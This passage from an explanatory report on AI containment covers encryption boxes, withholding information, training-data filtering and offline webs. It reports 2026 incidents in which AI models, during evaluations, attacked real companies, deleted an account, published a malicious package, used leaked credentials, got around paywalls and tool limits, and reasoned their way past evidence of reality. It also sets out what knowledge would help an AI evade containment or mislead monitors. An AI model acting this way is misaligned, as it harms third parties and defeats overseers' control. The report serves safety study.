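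In a 2010 argument about Christiano's box, a commenter expected a superintelligent AI to break the encryption. Christiano replied that an AI cannot outthink a correct proof and could escape only if one of the proof's assumptions was false. The security of FHE does rest on assumptions, because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Terrisse notes that such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which means whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. AI models have now helped to find mistaken assumptions in cryptography that people use every day, which makes it riskier to rely on this kind of assumption to contain an AI.

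The joint statement does not show that FHE itself is weak. Most practical FHE schemes rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published results on lattices in November, but the companies describe the newer weaknesses as unrelated to those results. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the November work includes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, which many FHE schemes use. Against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

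CIRG also reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. An AI inside an encrypted box on an ordinary computer could not carry out a quantum attack from there, as Christiano pointed out in 2010. But an outsider who kept a copy of the encrypted AI might be able to attack it later with a large quantum computer, so the box might not keep its contents secret.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing was good because the world is already replacing its older public-key algorithms. AI systems that are good at finding weaknesses can test the replacements before everyone depends on them. In the best case, the algorithms that survive will deserve more confidence than their predecessors. Green added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography relies.

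CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. This advice applies to the air-gapped networks described earlier, which join distant sites through two encryption devices from different suppliers. If both devices use the same algorithm, one mathematical weakness could defeat both. Physical disconnection, one-way links and gateway rules that block a destination don't depend on mathematical assumptions, so they would still block traffic if the encryption protecting data in transit failed.

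## Giving the system the least information

An AI system has to read its inputs to use them, so encryption cannot hide those inputs from it. To keep information from the system, an operator has to leave it out of the inputs. The principle of least information is to give a system only the information it needs for its task.

### Least privilege and the rules for secrets

Giving the system the least information extends the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the permissions its job requires, such as permission to read a database but not to change it. The operator can withdraw a permission when the task ends, but information is harder to take back because by then it may be in the agent's notes or in the training data of a later model.

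A second forerunner is the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US military in the 1970s. It sorts data and programs into levels, such as unclassified, secret and top secret. A program may not read data above its own level ("no read up"). It also may not write data to a lower level ("no write down"), because it could be copying secrets to where more people can read them. An agent that opens a customer's confidential files and then requests a public web page breaks the second rule, because the request sends data to the public internet. Strict enforcement would end the agent's web access as soon as it opened the first file.

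Bell–LaPadula lets every program read unclassified material. Least information goes further and withholds public material too, if the system could misuse it.

### What to withhold

Babcock and colleagues argue that an AI trying to evade containment would benefit from knowing what obstacles it faces. The table lists the reasons for withholding each kind of information and adds network layout, to which the same reasoning applies.

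| Information | How it could help a system defeat containment | What the system can no longer do well |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Manuals and version numbers point to known flaws | Write programs for that equipment |
| Operators | Personal details help it tailor persuasion, offers or threats | Fit its help to the user |
| Safeguards | Knowing what sets off an alarm shows it what to avoid | Understand why the gateway refused a request |
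| Network layout | A map shows which machines connect to the outside | Trace a network fault |
| The wider world | Psychology and literature show how people behave, and physics and engineering help it work out its surroundings | Most real-world tasks |

The easiest measure that Babcock and colleagues describe is a content filter on the data that researchers supply, backed by the researchers' judgement. A stricter one confines the AI to a virtual environment with few clues about the outside, like those in which systems learned to play Atari games. The most extreme would run all of the AI's computation inside a virtual world, with a proof that even a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce such a proof.

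Security engineers usually distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. Babcock and colleagues answer that researchers control everything a contained AI learns from, so they can keep secrets from it more reliably than from the public. That assumption was reasonable in 2017 for an AI developed in a laboratory, but it does not hold for a model trained on much of the web.

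### The information bounds

Information theory limits what a system can work out from the data it gets. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let X be what the operator wants to hide and D the data the system receives. The mutual information I(X;D) is the number of bits by which D reduces uncertainty about X, on average. It obeys

I(X;D) ≤ H(D) ≤ the length of D in bits,

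where H(D), the entropy of D, is the uncertainty about D before it arrives. If the system then computes some result Z from D alone,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

Mathematicians call this second rule the data-processing inequality. It means that a more intelligent system can extract more of the information D contains about X, but never more than D contains.

The limit protects a secret best when D is independent of it. If an operator generates a random 128-bit key and nothing that reaches the AI depends on that key, I(X;D) is zero, and even a superintelligence could do no better than guess the key at random.

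A few bits are enough for many other secrets. Thirty-three bits can single out one of the world's eight billion people, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Five characters of text can hold that many bits, and one 1,500-byte packet can hold more than 360 times as many. Suppose an AI learns its operator's sex, date of birth and home town, which has 10,000 people. About 5,000 of the townspeople share the operator's sex, about 14 of those share the birthday, and usually none of the 14 was born in the same year. These facts add up to about 35 bits, and each could appear in an ordinary email.

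A system that can ask questions collects more data over time. Even a gateway that replies only "allowed" or "refused" reveals up to one bit about its allowlist with each request. Babcock and colleagues make a similar point about experiments, which could let an AI learn about its environment "the hard way, as humanity has".

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a strong enough reasoner needs very little data. It imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140, living in a simulation on someone else's computer. The people see the stars flicker in a pattern, which turns out to be a series of picture frames from outside their universe. They have a long time to study each frame before the next arrives. They work out the physics of the outside world, come to understand the slower-witted beings who run the simulation, and eventually trick those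 beings into giving them a way to act in that world. The people represent an AI, and the beings outside represent its human operators. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The information bounds do not rule this out, since three frames of a million pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, hold 72 million bits. But few of these bits bear on the question. Three positions of the apple are just enough to fit a fall with constant acceleration, with none left to test the fit. Near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect, so the system could not tell from the frames which theory is right. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be among the hypotheses considered, and it would be there because the reasoner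 prefers certain kinds of simple law, not because of evidence from the apple.

The people in the story also have almost unlimited time to think, while a real system has limited computing power to search through possible explanations. And the people start with their own mathematics, physics and knowledge of how minds work. Babcock and colleagues contrast Yudkowsky's view with that of Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, who argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues found too little theoretical work to decide between the two views.

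The essay seems too confident about learning from nothing. But today's models do not start from nothing, and they may need even less new data than the essay supposes.

### Models that have already read the web

Let K stand for everything a model learned in training. The total it can know about X is

I(X;K,D) = I(X;K) + I(X;D|K),

where the second term is what D adds for a system that already knows K. A gateway controls only the second term. If 16 sandbox products are about equally common and the model knows all of them, it needs four bits to tell which one it is running in, and a single error message can supply them. AI companies also publish accounts of how they contain their models, and later models may train on those.

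Developers also cannot easily leave out the knowledge in the table above, because it is largely what customers pay for. A coding agent needs knowledge of operating systems, networks and common security flaws to write safe software, and an assistant that answers emails needs knowledge of how people respond to what they read.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can still remove narrower subjects before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless stand-in questions. Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model generated from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small language model classifies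 the remaining documents by whether they belong to the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training needed.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the biothreat questions when the test offered no answer choices to compare. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

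Filtering also made the models resistant to fine-tuning, in which someone who has a model's weights trains it further on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect that finding good text on a dangerous subject would be harder than the training itself.

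Filtering whole documents misses stray sentences, and models can learn from these. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect of removing tokens grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

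Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text a model of about one billion parameters had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical articles. With filtering alone, it took 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel. With the extra step, it took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

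One novel's worth of text is much less than the 300 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the two tests measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles quickly without learning the specific facts needed for an exam. Neither number is therefore a reliable measure of the strength of filtering in general.

Filtering also damages a model's knowledge of related subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the correct answers to test questions, rose by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and only 0.03 in general subjects. A developer who removed hacking from a coding model's training data should expect similar damage to the model's knowledge of how to secure a program.

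Someone also has to label the data correctly, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as the critical difficulty at scale. The paper discusses an alternative: steering knowledge of a subject into particular parameters during training, then deleting those parameters. It cites work in which this kind of method still worked when only half the harmful examples were labeled as harmful.

### Withheld knowledge that returns

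A model can use a fact it never learned if it can look the fact up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that online search can restore what training left out.

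An additional method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It made models fail even when given the abstract, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents combined.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents could read them directly, so the model adds little to what that person can do. This is less reassuring when the concern is the AI itself. A system behind a gateway usually cannot fine-tune itself, but it reads documents constantly. If a subject has been filtered out of the training data, the gateway must therefore also filter inbound pages on that subject. One practical advantage of this arrangement is that a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts, which comes close to least information in its original sense.

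Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in few documents. It has not reliably removed tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can show without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents rewritten to replace the missing facts with wrong ones. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions they were meant to fail. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

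### Anthropic's incidents: models with false information

False information can also reach a system by accident. In the Claude incidents of July 2026, mentioned in earlier sections, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, when in fact they did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, and it found three incidents across six runs. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about the internet connection. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of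 text. No prompt stated which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text at its intended target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed login details that the model used to enter the company's database.

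The third, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's application, but stopped after recognising the company's name.

The first search had missed some transcripts. While gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case as serious.

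### Who or what was to blame

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' values. The models had received false information and had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. At the end of August, the company blamed both the setup and the models. In its full assessment in September, it still named the misconfiguration as the immediate cause but withdrew its earlier claims about what the models believed. It faulted the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

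The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the site "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real attack. One step later, it concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1 per cent of its steps during the incident.

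A false statement in the prompt cannot easily explain that gap. Suppose a reasoner starts out 99 per cent sure that the prompt is true, then meets independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven such signs, it should think it is probably on the real internet. The signs in these tests were not fully independent, since a good enough replica would produce them all, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations, which may have inclined the models towards concluding that this was one too. Still, Mythos 5 had far more than seven signs. The incident also fits poorly with *That Alien Message*, because a highly capable system had abundant evidence about its surroundings and reached the wrong conclusion.

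Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the target was real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed near 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of replays with that message it looked for a simulated route instead.

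The false statement mattered less for Opus 4.7. The model had not been told its limits, and although it recognised that the company was real, it assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

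Anthropic did not report rerunning the full tests with a truthful prompt, so the effect of the false statement alone is unknown. The statement was probably not necessary for this kind of behaviour. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner had built every environment. That explains how the models got online, but the replays show that they responded quite differently once they had access. METR has agreed to investigate independently, for eight weeks at first.

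The false belief could also mislead the safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor worked better with less information in this case, which supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its automated permission reviewer.

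Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still holds if the network is misconfigured, and it gives the model no reason to explain away a working connection. The timing of a reminder also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

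In its guidance, Anthropic also asks testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. This gives the model some details of the network layout that a strict least-information policy would withhold. Operators can satisfy both aims by telling the system where its limits are but not how they enforce them. For example, they have to tell a model that a company's website is off limits if it is to avoid the site, but they don't have to tell it which monitor they are using.

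## Learning from stored copies of the outside world

An offline web is a stored copy of web pages that gives an AI system outside information without a live connection. How much the system loses by working offline depends on what it needs the information for.

### Four ways a model learns from outside data

Initial training already runs offline, because developers gather a fixed collection of text beforehand and the model learns to predict the next word in it without requesting any web pages. ClimbMix, a web collection that *CORE* (2026) uses to test search agents, holds 400 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is about 1.6 terabytes, which would cross a 10-gigabit one-way link in 21 minutes.

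In later training, which uses reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with a browser or a command line, a program scores each result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The Decoder describes OpenAI training agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. If 100,000 machines each requested a page every ten seconds, they would make 36 million requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, 300,000 people would have to work at the same time to approve them by hand.

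A model in use can look things up, but its weights don't change, so it keeps what it finds only while the text stays in its input. Developers also update models from time to time, by training them further on newer text or releasing a successor.

| Way of learning | When the model needs outside data | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Before training starts | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Constantly, in many small requests | Removes the live sites on which the model would practise |
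| Looking things up during use | When a question arrives | Limits answers to what the store holds |
| Later updates | Every few weeks or months | Delays them until someone brings in new data |

Isolation does the most harm to reinforcement learning and to look-ups, but for different reasons. An agent in training can usually practise as well on a year-old page as on a current one, but it misses out on variety and on sites that respond to its actions. Look-ups suffer because stored pages go out of date, which matters when a customer asks whether the trains are running.

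### How an offline web works

The operator first collects pages with a crawler outside the boundary, then runs a cleaning program to discard what the model cannot use. *CORE*, for example, uses a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. Cleaning removed redirects and articles shorter than 200 characters and truncated very long ones, which left 6,083,989 documents. A general-purpose store would be much larger. A billion pages of plain text at 10 kilobytes each would take up 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second one-way link could carry in a little over two hours. With images and layout, at one megabyte a page, the transfer would take more than nine days.

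Next, the operator builds an index, since reading a billion pages for every search would take too long. A keyword index lists the pages on which each word appears. A standard formula, BM25, then ranks pages by how often they contain the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for page length. An embedding index matches pages by meaning. A model turns each page into a long list of numbers, and pages about similar things get similar lists, so a search for "car" can find a page that says "automobile" instead.

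*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses both techniques to search a fixed collection without the live web. It also tests letting the agent search the unindexed files with ordinary command-line tools. That is practical for a small collection, but reading 10 terabytes at one gigabyte per second would take almost three hours per search.

Suppose the coding agent from the first section searches for an error message it has encountered. The harness passes the query to a search server inside the boundary, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. When the agent picks an address, the harness looks it up in the store and returns the saved copy without contacting the site. If the store has no copy, the agent gets an error.

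When an agent reads a stored copy of a website, the site's owner never receives the request, so the agent can't send the owner a secret by hiding it in a web address. The agent's commands go only to the operator's own server. This is probably as close to read-only browsing as anyone can get, though Turchin doubted that internet access could ever be read-only. The operator still has to protect the server, because the agent sends it thousands of requests and a flaw in it could give the agent a way into other systems.

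### Sites that need clicks and forms

A saved page from an online shop can show a product, but its "buy" button sends a request to a server that the copy does not include. *World of Bits*, a research platform from 2017, offered an early solution by recording the server's responses as well. Paid workers demonstrated tasks on real websites, and the platform stored the traffic to give agents a repeatable offline approximation of each site.

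A recording contains only the replies to requests that someone made while recording. A flight-search form with five fields and four options in each has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible submissions. If a worker demonstrates one search, the recording has no replies for the other 1,023, and an agent that learns by trial and error will try many of them.

The alternative is a working imitation, with a real program and a database behind the pages. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's offline web, describes WebArena as an academic forerunner. WebArena includes a shop, a forum, a content management system and a site for collaborative software development, which researchers can run on their own machines. Its scoring program can check what the agent achieved, for example whether a code repository it was asked to create exists on the simulated site. On a live site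 this check would be harder, and each practice run would leave a real repository behind.

The web has far more kinds of site than any team can copy by hand. Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call training on the live web unsafe and impossible to reproduce, but they also describe human-made environments as costly and scarce. Their system, WebFactory, generates environments and tasks automatically, which should increase the supply. However, generated sites may be tidier than real ones, and an agent that has practised only on tidy sites may struggle with log-in pages, pop-ups and slow connections.

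A model that has submitted thousands of forms on simulated sites during training without affecting anybody might also be more likely to mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. Anthropic's practice of phrasing limits as instructions helps here, because the model can follow an instruction without knowing whether a site is real.

### The change of October 2026

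In October 2026, OpenAI replaced live internet access with an offline web for frontier training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the rule covers all training of the company's most advanced models and will stay until better safeguards are in place. According to Huxiu, OpenAI saved and indexed a large amount of real web content, which it now uses for all reinforcement learning on frontier models. Models can still run code and operate a browser, within each task's permissions.

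According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, but thinks it also gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control.

The change surprised some. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026) notes that employees of frontier laboratories had insisted such isolation was nearly infeasible. It quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that separating data centres from the internet would require research teams to be "embedded inside of data centers in Iowa". Adler was unsure whether the safety benefit justified such a large burden for a company acting alone.

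Adler's objection applies to an air gap around the whole data centre, which would cut off the staff as well as the models. An offline web removes only the models' access, so researchers can keep working from their own offices. This is more convenient, but the boundary is incomplete. Huxiu reports that the training systems keep some outside connections for performance measurements, logs and identity checks, and OpenAI says it cannot yet remove them.

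Anthropic similarly ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations on 9 October, according to Constantin, who links to the company's report. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the restriction will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

The report from that day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers all of them much less severe than the July incidents and says they had minimal real-world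 effect.

An offline web would have prevented the outside effects in every category. A saved page has no server to run commands on, a form submitted to it reaches nobody, and paywalled data is not in the store unless the operator put it there. A newly created short link would produce an error. The model might still try these things, so operators keep all the evidence about its behaviour if they record the failed attempts.

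OpenAI also offers customers a version of this called offline web search, a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that makes ChatGPT search the company's indexed and cached pages instead of the live web. Administrators can switch it on for particular members through a restrictive setting called Lockdown Mode, and some workspaces for regulated organisations have it by default. It is stricter than the address check described earlier, which still loads pages live.

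OpenAI warns in its help article that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version, and it promises no refresh schedule for any particular address. Search Engine Roundtable, citing the same article, notes that ChatGPT's offline search cannot retrieve a page that is in neither the index nor the cache.

### What missing pages cost

If the store lacks even a small fraction of the pages that agents need, a large share of tasks can be missing at least one page. Suppose the store holds a fraction c of those pages, a task needs n pages, and pages go missing independently. The chance that the store holds every page for the task is cⁿ. With 95 per cent coverage and ten pages per task, this is 0.95¹⁰, so the store has all the pages for only about 60 per cent of tasks.

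| Share of needed pages in the store | Tasks needing 1 page | Tasks needing 10 pages | Tasks needing 30 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

To keep 95 per cent of the ten-page tasks, the store would have to hold about 99.5 per cent of the needed pages.

Missing pages tend to cluster. If a crawler cannot enter a site, the store lacks every page on it, and the gaps fall on the few tasks that need that site. If each task needs ten pages and the store has 95 per cent coverage, the most concentrated gaps would leave 5 per cent of tasks with none of their pages and the rest with all of them. If the gaps were spread so that no task lost more than one page, half the tasks would be affected. The share of tasks with every page they need therefore lies between 50 and 95 per cent, and is probably above the roughly 60 per cent expected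 if pages went missing independently.

Many facts appear on more than one page. If a task needed ten facts, each on two pages, and each page had an independent 95 per cent chance of being in the store, about 97.5 per cent of such tasks could still be answered. An offline web is therefore much better for common questions, such as how a popular programming language works, than for obscure ones.

Missing pages can also cause a security problem, because an agent that cannot finish its task may look for another way to get the information. A blocked search came before one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026. Designers can reduce this risk by including training tasks for which "the store does not contain this" is the correct answer and earns full marks.

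### What old pages cost

Pages in the store also become outdated. If 1 per cent of the needed pages change each week, the share still current after t weeks is 0.99ᵗ, which is 77 per cent after 26 weeks. The next table combines this with 95 per cent coverage for tasks that need ten pages. Many changes, such as spelling corrections, do not affect the fact an agent needs, so the last column assumes that one change in ten matters.

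| Age of the store | Needed pages unchanged | Ten-page tasks with every page present and unchanged | Same, if one change in ten matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 weeks | 96% | 40% | 58% |
| 13 weeks | 88% | 16% | 53% |
| 26 weeks | 77% | 4% | 46% |
| 52 weeks | 59% | 0.3% | 36% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of ten or more for old stores, so an operator who wants to predict the loss has to measure which changes matter. Pages also change at very different rates. A price may change every hour, while an article about a medieval battle can stay the same for years, so a sensible schedule would refresh prices and news far more often than history.

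Refreshing a stored copy can take little bandwidth. If 1 per cent of a 10-terabyte store changes in a week, the 100 gigabytes of new material crosses a 10-gigabit link in 80 seconds. Most of the work is finding out which pages have changed and scanning the new versions before they enter.

The table leaves out pages that did not exist when the crawler ran. These are a particular problem for the coding agent, whose user wanted to know why a program fails with the newest version of a library. If the developers released that version after the last refresh, the store has no documentation for it. The agent may then find the old documentation and confidently give a wrong answer. Putting the date of each copy beside its text would at least let the model warn the user.

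When the store holds the right page, retrieval makes up for a gap in the model's knowledge quite well, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they put the relevant abstract in their filtered models' prompts. An operator can therefore update the store without retraining the model.

Staleness matters much less in training and testing. *CORE* used a copy of Wikipedia that was three years old. If 1 per cent of articles change each week, only about a fifth would be unchanged after that long, but comparisons between agents remain fair because they all search the same copy and are graded against the same reference answers. In reinforcement learning, developers can write the tasks from the saved pages, so that the correct answers match them.

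### Fixed collections against live browsing

BrowseComp, a widely used test, has 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, which agents answer by browsing the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) adapts the test by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. The designers wanted the collection to include the complete evidence for every answer and enough distracting pages to make the search difficult, while staying small enough to keep computing costs down. *CORE* reports that it has 100,195 documents for 830 questions, or about 121 per question.

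Because the designers tried to include all the evidence, this test measures how well an agent searches when the answer is available. It does not measure what an agent loses when pages are missing, which is the main risk of using an offline web in practice. The collection of 100,000 pages is also far smaller than the internet, although the distracting pages partly make up for this.

For the same reason, the difference between a model's scores on the two tests is not a reliable measure of how much isolation lowers performance. The fixed version has about a third fewer questions, a different search engine and a collection that people assembled around the answers. Any of these differences could raise or lower the score.

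*CORE* also describes another version of the test, which applies the same questions to ClimbMix, which other people had built without these questions in mind. This version is closer to an operator's real position, because an operator has to fill the store before knowing what agents will ask.

A fixed collection makes results repeatable. *CAFE* (2026) says that live search is more realistic but that its constantly changing results make controlled comparisons difficult. In one of its experiments, a small model with seven billion parameters, trained on other search tasks, took the fixed test after each stage of training. Its share of exactly correct answers rose from 4.4 to 7.7 per cent.

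Every version of the model searched the same documents, so newly published pages cannot explain the improvement. Chance might still explain part of it, because the test had a limited number of questions. The last training method raised the score from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent, a difference of about seven correct answers if the test used all 830 questions.

### Fewer leaked answers and less hostile text

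A test that allows live web access gets easier to cheat on as it ages, because people post its questions and solutions online. A copy of the web made before the test appeared cannot contain them. With a later copy, the operator can search for each question's wording and remove the matching pages. Neither method helps if the answers were in the model's initial training data.

The operator can also scan the store for hostile instructions before any agent reads it. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 training machines request 864 million pages a day, and if those pages came from the live web, each would need a scan on arrival. A store of a billion pages needs a billion scans once, plus about 10 million a week for changed pages. The operator can therefore use a slower and more thorough scanner.

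Attackers also cannot add text to a stored page, show one version to people and another to AI agents, or adjust an attack after seeing how an agent responds. An agent that follows their instructions cannot send them anything, just as it could not from behind an air gap.

Some hostile text will get in, though. If one page in 100,000 contains it and the scanner catches 99 per cent, a store of a billion pages still holds 100 hostile pages. Agents may read these repeatedly until someone removes them, and a training run could repeat the same bad example many times. But deleting a page once protects every agent that uses the store.

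### Delay and computing power

The clearest account of how isolation hampers a laboratory's research comes from August 2026, before OpenAI announced its offline web. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face breach in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then examined the other workloads one by one.

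Some of them resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads for its Astra model were waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment work had priority in the queue, which limited the halt's disruption to research meant to make the models safer.

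Another pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a model reached the internet during training. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. Some of OpenAI's research continued during them, so it presumably lost less progress than that. The second pause resulted from a failure of isolation, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that delay to isolating models.

Monitoring continually uses extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of that used for the inference being monitored (running a model rather than adjusting its weights). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring covers all training and evaluation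 with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra.

A laboratory with a fixed number of processors that monitored all its inference at this rate would get about 17 per cent less work from them, because 1/1.2 is 0.83. If only a quarter of its inference needed monitoring, the loss would be just under 5 per cent. An offline web does not remove this loss, but isolation does not cause it either, since a model with live access would need to be monitored at least as closely.

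Anthropic's work slowed too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved some teams to security work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous role. Anthropic also used a pause in its evaluations to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

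These accounts leave out figures that another laboratory would need to decide whether to do the same. OpenAI's August statement does not give the cost of the delays. The press reports on its offline web, including Constantin's and Huxiu's, do not give the size of the store, the age of its pages or any change in how well models trained on it browse. To measure that change, a developer could train two instances of one model with the same computing power, one on live sites under close supervision and the other on stored copies, and then test both on live sites that neither had visited.

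## How a gateway failed at OpenAI in 2026

Before OpenAI moved frontier training to an offline web, its research environment relied on gateways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past them during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, traces the failure to April.

### The design before the incident

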